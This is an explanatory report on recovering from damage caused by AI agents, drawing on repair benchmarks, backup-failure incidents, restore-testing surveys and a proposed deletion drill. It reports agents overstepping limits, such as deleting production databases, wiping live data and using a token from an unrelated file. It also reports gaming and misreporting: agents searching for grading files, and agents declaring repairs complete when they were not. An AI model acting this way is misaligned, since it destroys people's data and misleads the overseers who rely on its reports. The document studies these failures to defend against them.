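It can be reasonable to let the agent that caused the damage repair it, because it is already connected, has a record of its own commands, and can start within seconds. But it may still be relying on the assumption that led to the accident. An agent that deleted a production database because it mistook it for a test copy could plan the repair on the same assumption. Benchmarks mostly use faults that researchers planted, so they provide little direct evidence of how well agents repair damage they caused themselves, but they do show what goes wrong when agents attempt repairs.

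### Repairs that destroy data

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 repair and set-up tasks on physical servers, virtual machines and containers. Each of 18 configurations, which paired an agent program with a model, had three attempts per task, for a total of 648 attempts. The agents had full administrator rights and typically half an hour.

In one task, the agent had to recover an SQLite database using pages from its write-ahead log. Opening such a database can make SQLite process the log automatically and discard those pages. With 13 of the 18 configurations, the agent at least once opened the database before saving a copy of the log. Only five configurations solved the task every time. Even that result may overstate the agents' ability, because most of their searches for the grading files happened on this task.

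Other tasks used Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. The agents had to reconcile the copies or repair the network between servers. Some deleted live data from one of the copies, or wiped a server so that it would rejoin the others after a network fault. The cluster can look healthy after a server is wiped, but any changes that only that server held are lost.

Destructive file deletions seem to be rare. An AI reviewer flagged three among 16,511 recorded commands. However, Gao and colleagues had logs for only 515 attempts, and they warn that an unflagged command wasn't necessarily safe.

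The repairs passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, but 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, such as through a restart. They passed 38.9% of the checks for leftovers such as old settings or an incident still marked as open, although only two tasks had such checks. One of those tasks came from a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity did not match the central register. Some agents corrected the mismatch but cut off a neighbouring server.

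### Faults that strike midway

An agent's task can also fail halfway, and its next step may then do more damage than the fault. *UndoBench* tests how agents respond to such failures, using 36 workflows, including payments and database changes, and 36 fault scenarios. Each trial has two runs from the same starting conditions, one with a fault and one without. The benchmark scores recovery separately and counts only trials in which the agent finished the fault-free run, so being unable to do the task doesn't lower the recovery score.

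The main test used 12 of the workflows and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The fault was a lost reply, as when a payment service charges a customer but the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation. The agents finished 83.5% of the fault-free runs. Among those trials, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. As a recovery method, resending the request up to three times duplicated an effect, such as a charge, in 53.3% of trials.

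Larger commercial models did no better. With simple resending, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together recovered in 21.5% of the trials that counted. In a further test on four workflows, the results depended heavily on when the fault occurred.

| When the fault struck | Recovered by resending | Recovered by checking first, then resending |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
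| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 75% |

Checking first means asking the service whether the change has already gone through. When a fault interrupted a change partway, this worked in only one of the four workflows. There, the agent could see that a new service was already running and only had to direct traffic to it. In another workflow, Git had left behind a lock file that blocked every further attempt. An agent in that position needs a way to see the half-finished state and a permitted way to repair it.

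The researchers also made all 12 services recognise repeated requests, which only some had done before. The commercial models' recovery score rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and duplicates disappeared. Much of the low score therefore came from how the services handled repeats, which a team can often fix without waiting for a better model.

### How STRATUS decides what to keep

STRATUS lets agents try risky repairs on a live system and reverses those that make things worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built it for services that run on Kubernetes. It works as follows:

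1. A detection agent notices a fault and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause. Neither can change anything.
2. A mitigation agent plans a repair. STRATUS records the current state, stops its other agents from making changes, and lets the mitigation agent run up to 20 commands. This group of commands is a transaction.
3. Whenever a command changes something, STRATUS adds the command and the item's earlier state to the top of a stack.
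4. At the end of the transaction, STRATUS measures how severe the system's problems are. If the severity is no higher than at the start, it keeps the changes.
5. If the severity has risen, an undo agent works down the stack and reverses the latest change first.
6. STRATUS checks whether the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and all components are healthy. If not, it tries another plan, up to nine more times.

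The undo agent follows the stack without making any decisions of its own. This avoids the problem in the Replit case, where the user had to rely on a model's assessment of whether recovery was possible.

The severity score is w₁A + w₂V + w₃L, where A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. A complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Suppose the score is 15 and the agent stops a program, patches it and restarts it. The score might rise to 22 while the program is stopped and then fall to 11, so STRATUS keeps the patch. If the agent installs a faulty version instead and the score ends at 30, STRATUS reverses the changes and the score returns to 15.

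Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression: between transactions, the severity is never higher than when STRATUS first detected the fault. This holds because reading doesn't change the system, and every transaction either ends with the severity no higher than before or returns the system to its earlier state.

The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time, that no transaction exceeds the command limit, and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Exact undo is the hardest of these to achieve. STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse, and can replace some with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo still isn't possible for some application data and for effects on outside systems.

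In *CoAgent* (2026), before acting, each tool saves the information needed to undo the action. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls an undo that leaves an external consequence in place "phantom compensation".

The guarantee also doesn't cover the middle of a transaction, when the score was 22 and customers may have been unable to use the service. The score includes only what the monitoring detects. If an agent deleted the online shop's archive of old orders and no alert covered it, the score would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the deletion. Even if STRATUS reversed the transaction, its stack records the state of Kubernetes resources, so it wouldn't restore the rows of a dropped table.

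### What undo adds

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in two benchmarks. Using GPT-4o, it solved 69.2% of those in AIOpsLab and 50% of those in ITBench, compared with 46.2% and 9.2% for the best rival.

| Version | AIOpsLab problems solved, of 13 | ITBench problems solved, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 | 9 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |

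On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little without undo, because each new plan started from the state the failed one had left. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the number of problems solved. Restarting the affected programs was enough to solve eight of the 18 problems, and a restart seldom leaves anything to undo. Undo therefore seems most valuable when failed repairs cause damage of their own, as they easily can in production. The problem sets are small, though, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

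In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on STRATUS, tested it again on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the faults, the highest rate in the study, which they credit to its ability to undo and retry. But Claude Code, a general coding agent without STRATUS's undo stack, repaired 75.6% with the same model.

The order reversed when the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances like those in a busy production system. STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. Clark and colleagues found that all the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they saw. Unrelated alerts could also have raised the severity score after a good repair and made STRATUS undo the repair, but the study didn't test this.

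Nearly all of this evidence comes from test systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, concludes the same about STRATUS and similar methods for making agents reliable.

### Knowing when a repair is finished

Newer agents often find the right repair quickly but fail to finish it properly. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran 3,000 trials with ten combinations of agent and model on 20 tasks. A repair passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the repair lasted, and the agent had damaged nothing else. The best combination passed 64.3% of its trials.

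Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. In 340 of the 672 failures, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered when the agent declared the job done. Often the agent had fixed the cause but left damage behind, such as a backlog of jobs or duplicated records. Another 329 failed a safety check, often because the agent had kept adjusting settings and spoiled its own repair.

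| After making the full repair | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed nothing more | 638 | 70% |
| The agent made further changes | 931 | 53% |

More reasoning helped very little. Among the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial more than doubled. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials and declared the repair complete in 549 of them, so an outside check for completeness would probably help more than extra reasoning.

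### Who should run the recovery

A person should still be in charge of repairing valuable data. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 test on live PostgreSQL databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. They also cite the R2Act study, where agents chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. Agents are improving quickly, so these gaps may already be smaller, but an agent that diagnoses a problem correctly may still choose a bad fix.

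Agents can do much of the repair work if each has different powers. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes one agent that can only read and diagnose, another that suggests repairs and a third that reviews them. An ordinary program checks every suggested repair against fixed rules before carrying it out, and it accepts only seven kinds of action. The system's safety therefore doesn't depend on the agents' judgement, though they could still choose a permitted action that doesn't help.

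A separate reviewer also helped in the one test that begins after an agent has done harm. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) used 50 desktop tasks in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, including one in which an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. They argue that the agent should then stop its original task and work on recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten recovery plans for each task, and the reviewer, a much smaller model trained on people's choices between plans, picked one. The researchers estimate that people would prefer the result to Claude's unaided recovery 67% of the time.

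That figure measures raters' preferences, and Li and colleagues didn't report how much of the damage each recovery reversed. The raters tended to favour quick, narrow plans over thorough ones. That preference could be a poor guide after a deletion, because saving the evidence first takes time and has no visible benefit until something else goes wrong.

The agent that caused the damage can probably help most by reporting what it ran and what it believed it was doing, which the team can compare with the harness's log. A person or a second agent can then run the recovery with credentials that allow it to create a restored copy but not to change the damaged original.

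### An order of work

The evidence supports doing the work in a particular order, although that order combines separate findings rather than coming from one experiment. At the online shop, for example, the agent deleted 300 real orders at 14:03:20, and the staff discovered the deletion at 16:10.

1. **Stop further changes.** The staff revoke the agent's credentials and pause scheduled jobs that change the orders or delete old backups.
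2. **Preserve the damaged state.** They take a snapshot of the database as it is and save its log and the agent's command history where nobody working on the recovery can delete them. They do this before any diagnostic tool opens the data, because of the mistake that so many agents made with SQLite. If the shop has to close for ten minutes meanwhile, it misses about seven orders.
3. **Restore to a separate copy.** They rebuild the database as it stood at 14:03:19 on a new server, leaving the original untouched.
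4. **Check the copy.** Someone other than the agent that ran the restore confirms that the 300 orders are there, compares the totals with the payment company's records and runs the shop's software on the copy. A message that the restore succeeded isn't enough.
5. **Switch, or copy the missing rows back.** Here the staff copy the rows back to keep the newer orders. They then watch the shop under normal traffic, avoid further adjustments, and keep the snapshot until they are sure nothing else is missing.

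This order suits lost or corrupted data. If a faulty release is blocking customers but the data is intact, the team should roll it back at once and investigate afterwards, because any preparation prolongs the outage. If the release is also writing bad data, the team should roll it back to stop further changes, then follow the other four steps.

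## How often recovery is tested and what a test shows

This repair work doesn't help if the backup can't be restored, and many teams first find out whether theirs can during an accident. Teams can find out earlier by running a restore test, in which they restore a backup for practice and check that the result is usable. They differ widely in what they accept as usable.

### Five levels of test

| Check | What the team confirms | A fault it can miss |
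|---|---|---|
| Job | The backup program reported success | The program copied the wrong database |
| File | The backup exists and a program can read all of it | The current database software can't load it |
| Database | The restored database starts and answers a query | Half the orders are missing |
| Data | Totals and individual records match a separate source | The shop's software can't connect to the new server |
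| Service | Customers can use the whole service again within its RTO | The agent's credentials could have deleted the backup |

A program can run the job and file checks after every backup at almost no cost. The service check takes staff time and a second set of servers, so teams do it less often.

Official requirements don't always specify how thorough a restore test must be. Item 11.5 of the *Controls Assessment Specification*, a guide to measuring compliance with a widely used list of security controls, requires an organisation to restore a sample of its backups at least every three months and report the percentage that work properly. If the last test is older than that, the score is zero. But the guide assumes the organisation already knows what a working restore looks like. One team could stop testing once the database starts while another runs its whole service on the copy, and both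 could report 100%.

A restore test also needs to measure how long recovery takes. Venkitachalapathy and Kiwlekar's *Validate recovery readiness with Amazon Backup restore testing* describes an imaginary company with a four-hour recovery time objective whose database takes six hours to restore because someone changed a setting. The data comes back intact, so only the check on restore time would fail. The AWS feature they describe restores backups on a schedule, and a team can run it in a separate account so that tests don't touch production.

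### Grigorev's nightly test

Before the deletion at DataTalks.Club, Grigorev had never fully tested a restore from start to finish. He now has an automated test that runs every night:

1. At 02:00 AWS makes its regular automated backup of the database.
2. At about 03:00 a small program creates a new database server from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. A second program counts the rows in one table, to check that the database answers queries.
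4. If the check passes, the program stops the new server but keeps it, so Grigorev pays for storage and not for computing.
5. The program then deletes the previous night's copy.

This is a database check, and a good one for a person working alone. It also leaves him with a standby copy that he could start without waiting for a restore if production went down, though the copy would be missing everything since 02:00.

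The nightly test does little to check the data itself. A row count would expose an empty table if the program compared it with the previous night's count, but Grigorev doesn't mention such a comparison. If an agent gave every student the same score, the count wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the number of rows would stay the same. By the following night, the standby copy would contain the wrong scores too. The test also doesn't cover the application servers, load balancers and network that the agent deleted in February.

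The test restores the automated backup, the kind that disappeared along with Grigorev's database. He also keeps copies in S3 in case that happens again, but he doesn't describe testing them. The standby copy partly makes up for this because it is a separate server, although an agent with full rights over his single AWS account could delete it too.

### Two backups that failed

GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost data in January 2017 after several of its backup methods had failed unnoticed. No AI was involved, but running a valid command on the wrong target is a typical agent mistake. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), a replica had fallen behind the main database, and engineers had to empty the replica's data directory before recopying the data. One of them emptied the main server's directory by mistake and stopped the command after a second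 or two, but it had already removed about 300 gigabytes.

The engineers then looked for a copy to restore.

| Copy | Condition when GitLab needed it |
|---|---|
| Nightly export to S3 | Missing, and the bucket was empty |
| Replica | Already emptied for the repair |
| Azure disk snapshots | Never switched on for the database servers |
| Nightly snapshot for the staging system | Almost 24 hours old |
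| Extra snapshot for the staging system | About six hours old |

GitLab's nightly export had been failing because it ran version 9.2 of the export program, while the database used PostgreSQL 9.6. Each failure triggered an e-mail, but the receiving mail server rejected these e-mails because they lacked the required authentication. Staff saw no failure alerts and assumed the exports were working. A daily automated check of the bucket's contents would have found the problem without restoring anything.

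GitLab recovered from the six-hour-old snapshot, which existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a load test that afternoon. Copying it back took about 18 hours because the staging system used cheap, slow disks. Only a timed, full-size restore would have revealed that delay in advance. The staging copy also lacked the settings that notify other programs of changes, because GitLab removes them so that tests don't send real messages. The engineers had to recover those settings separately. GitLab estimates that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 user accounts.

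GitLab had not tested the exports regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. Afterwards it began taking hourly snapshots, put a backup monitor on a public web page, and planned to run automated restore tests and appoint an owner for the safety of its data.

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* until 2027 because the finished edit had been deleted. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the loss happened five weeks before the planned premiere on 22 November and that there was no backup to restore from. The newspaper Aftonbladet described many hundreds of days of lost work, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent that the production company, Mastiff, had let into its server. TV4 at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown"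 and said it didn't know about any AI involvement. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) called the AI claim disputed on the day it appeared.

TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake, with no AI involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. None of these reports covers how the backup failed or when anyone had last tested it. This case shouldn't count as an agent accident unless new evidence appears, because the original claim came from unnamed sources and TV4's finding comes from an investigation and a named executive.

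The editors can rebuild the season because the raw footage survived. But a restore test can cover the wrong data. If Mastiff had practised restoring only camera files, the test could have passed while the edit, which took far longer to replace, had no working backup.

### How often organisations test

Three of the most relevant recent surveys come from companies that sell backup or recovery products, and so benefit when customers worry about recovery: Keepit's *New survey highlights gap between perceived AI readiness and tested disaster recovery* (2026), Quest Software's *The State of ITDR 2026* (2026) and Dell's *Cyber Resilience In Action* (2026). One business objective listed in Dell's report is to position the company as a "thought leader". Forrester, a research firm, produced a fourth survey, *The State of Disaster Recovery Preparedness 2026* (2026), with a trade journal.

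| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keepit | 301 IT decision-makers in six countries | Tests of disaster recovery plans | 32% test monthly |
| Quest Software | 650 IT and security staff and executives | Actual tests of recovering login systems | 24% every six months, 44% yearly, 8% every two years, 24% never |
| Dell | 850 IT decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Tests of RTO and RPO | About 64% monthly or continuously |
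| Forrester | 33 disaster recovery decision-makers | Running production at a second site | 40% at least once a year |

These percentages don't measure the same thing. Dell's figure is twice Keepit's, partly because about half of it is firms that chose "continuously / ongoing monitoring". A firm could choose that answer if its software checks that backups finish on time, even if nobody restores anything. Quest Software's question is the clearest, because it excluded tabletop exercises, in which people only talk through a plan. But it covers only the systems that manage logins and permissions, and the respondents came from Quest Software's own customers and user community.

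In Keepit's survey, 94% of respondents were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but 52% had doubts about whether they did. At least 46% gave both answers, so the 94% figure is probably weaker evidence of confidence than it appears. Keepit's *Agentic AI is moving fast. Is disaster recovery keeping up?* reports that respondents rated their readiness for such scenarios at only 3.16 out of 5 on average. Recovery is tested monthly by 32% of respondents, and some of the other 68% may test it every quarter or every year.

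Forrester's question comes closest to a service check, because respondents had to have run real production work at the second site. But only 33 people answered, and even if they were a random sample, a result of 40% would be compatible with a true share from about 25% to 56%. Forrester says many respondents know more about disaster recovery than average, so the true share may be lower. Second sites also usually hold replicated data, so a team could switch to one successfully every year and still have no way to undo a deletion.

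Usage logs avoid some of these problems. Keepit (2026) analysed anonymised logs of the backups and restores its customers made in 2025. The trade site Channel Insider reported that 72% of Keepit's small and medium-sized customers made no restores that year, and about 78% made no bulk restores (Smith, 2026). Testing a restore means restoring something, so at least 72% of these customers didn't test their Keepit backups that year, though they may have tested other backups. Keepit copies data from online services such as Microsoft 365, so its logs show little about production databases.

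The logs don't show whether customers who did restore something were testing or had lost a file. About 90% of restores were single-file downloads, which look more like responses to everyday accidents than tests. Keepit's claim that customers test login systems a quarter as often as office software is based on numbers of restores, according to Campus Technology's *Survey*, and people probably delete documents by mistake more often than login settings.

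Larger customers did better. Keepit reports that nine in ten enterprises have validated bulk recovery. In *Introducing the Keepit Annual Data Report 2026*, Keepit's chief technology officer, Østergaard (2026), says more cautiously that nine in ten show signs of being mature enough to support larger-scale recovery, which could be true even if fewer have practised it.

Widely publicized outages don't seem to change these habits. Keepit found no increase in restores after the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed Windows computers around the world, or after Microsoft's outages in October 2025. Neither event destroyed much data, so customers may not have seen a reason to check their backups.

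The closest government figure for comparison doesn't count restore tests. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) reports in *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) that 22% of government entities reached at least the second overall level of the Essential Eight, a security standard whose backup rules include restore tests. The share was 15% a year earlier, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. An entity has to meet the requirements for all eight measures, including software updates and secure logins, so many that fell short may still test their backups. The 22% is therefore only a rough minimum for the share that do.

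### Whether frequent testing improves recovery

Dell's blog post *Resilience Debt* states that organisations that test recovery at least monthly have a 55% success rate, compared with 35% for those that test less often. According to Dell's full report, however, these figures compare organisations by how often they simulated cyberattacks, which needn't include restoring a backup. The success rate covers recovery from either a drill or a real incident.

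That second detail alone could create a gap. An organisation that drills every month will often be reporting on a recent drill, with staff ready and a plan to follow, while one that seldom drills is more likely to be reporting on a real attack, which is harder to recover from.

The two groups also differ in other ways. Dell found that 39% of organisations considered their security strategy fully established and continuously improved. These organisations recovered successfully 65% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest. They also ran more simulations, averaging six a year rather than four, and may have better staff, larger budgets or simpler systems.

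Differences in strategy maturity could explain part of Dell's 20-point gap in success rates between organisations that run monthly simulations and the rest. Dell doesn't report how many organisations of each type run them monthly, so this example assumes that 30% of those with mature strategies do, compared with 15% of the others, and that simulations have no effect on recovery. Mature organisations would then make up 56% of the monthly group but only 34% of the rest. The success rates would be about 47% and 39%, a gap of nearly nine points.

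Testing probably still helps, because a test can expose a fault like GitLab's while there is time to fix it, but Dell's survey can't show by how much. Better evidence would come from following the same organisations before and after they began testing more often, and counting only real incidents.

### What a run of successful tests proves

Suppose every restore has the same probability of failing, p, and the results are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n successes and no failures, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

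p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, a run of that length without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Successful tests, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 (quarterly for a year) | 53% |
| 12 (monthly for a year) | 22% |
| 52 (weekly for a year) | 5.6% |
| 365 (nightly for a year) | 0.8% |

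Four successful restore tests are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, that half of all restores fail. To get the upper bound on the failure rate below 1%, a team needs 299 successful tests in a row, which is realistic only if the tests are automated.

Testing several backups at once provides less evidence when they are likely to fail together. A team that restores ten backups every quarter has 40 results after a year, which would put the bound at about 7% if the results were independent. But if the same script made all ten backups with the same encryption key, one fault would probably ruin them all, so the evidence would be closer to four tests than to 40.

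The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. A hundred successful exports from an older version of PostgreSQL wouldn't have shown that GitLab's export program could handle version 9.6. Forrester therefore recommends testing after major changes as well as on a schedule. Testing after changes matters more for teams whose agents change infrastructure every day, since each change could break the backups without anyone noticing.

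The bound applies only to what the test checks. After a year of nightly tests without a failure, Grigorev could be fairly confident that a database restored from an intact automated backup will start and let him count rows in a table. He would have learned nothing about whether an agent could delete that backup.

Frequent tests are probably more valuable for finding faults quickly than for proving a low failure rate. Suppose the online shop keeps 30 nightly copies and tests one every three months. If the backup program breaks the night after a test, the last good copy expires about a month later, and the shop has no usable backup for two months without knowing it. A weekly test would reveal the fault while more than three weeks of good copies remained. The interval between tests should therefore be much shorter than the time backups are kept.

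### A drill for agent mistakes

An ordinary restore test starts with an intact backup and a person who knows where it is. After an agent's mistake, the nearest backups may be gone, and people may not have noticed the damage yet. A team can test recovery under these conditions by using the agent's access to destroy a replica of the team's systems, then timing the recovery. The online shop could run such a drill as follows.

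1. **Build the replica.** The staff copy the shop's systems into a separate account, with as much data as production holds, and block all connections from it to production. They turn off e-mails and payments so that the drill doesn't affect customers.
2. **Copy the agent's access.** They create credentials with the same permissions as the agent's, but valid only in the replica. They also copy the agent's working folders and replace every password and token they find there with an equivalent for the replica. Otherwise the drill would miss an accident like the one at PocketOS, where the agent used a token from an unrelated file.
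3. **Place marked orders.** They add a test order every ten minutes and keep a list of them outside the replica. The last one to come back will show how much recent work the shop would really lose.
4. **Destroy everything within reach.** Without warning the people who will do the recovery, a script deletes the database and then tries to delete every snapshot and backup, clear deletion protection, shorten retention windows and schedule encryption keys for deletion. It records which requests the platform refuses.
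5. **Recover with other credentials.** The recovery team works from whatever is left and doesn't use any account that the script could have changed.
6. **Stop the clock when a customer could place an order.** The staff measure from the moment of the deletion, so that the result includes the time it took to notice.

A script is a better choice than a real agent for the destructive step of a recovery test, because the agent might stop and ask for permission. That would be welcome behaviour, but it would leave the recovery untested.

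Suppose the script runs at 10:00. Staff notice at 10:25 and get approval to open the locked backups at 11:10. The restore takes three hours and the checks another 30 minutes, so the shop reopens at 14:40. The drill has taken four hours and 40 minutes, which exceeds the four-hour RTO. A restore test would have recorded only the three-hour restore, which is within the RTO. The largest part of the difference is the 45-minute wait for approval.

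The shop may be more surprised by how much data it loses. It normally relies on point-in-time recovery, which would lose only a few minutes of orders. But the script deleted the automated backups and their log along with the database, and only the locked copy from 02:00 survived. The shop would lose eight hours of orders, about 320 in total, when its RPO is one hour. To fix this, it could send locked copies to the separate account every hour, or keep a copy of the log there.

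Once the basic drill works, the shop could repeat it with its normal login system unavailable. Quest Software's recovery teams report cases in which login rules kept administrators out, or attackers had switched off the recovery systems hours earlier. The shop could also have the script change one price in 50 instead of deleting anything, and see how many days pass before someone notices.

ASD (2024) recommends that Australian government entities practise their incident response plans at least every two years. That is probably not often enough for a team that keeps giving its agents new tools and permissions. Listing what the agent's credentials can delete takes much less work than the rest of the drill, so a team could repeat the listing whenever permissions change and run the full drill once or twice a year.

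One successful drill proves almost nothing about the failure rate, as the table shows. The main reason to run a drill is to find problems such as a missing approver or a log stored in the wrong place. After fixing them, the team should run the drill again, because the new arrangement is untested.
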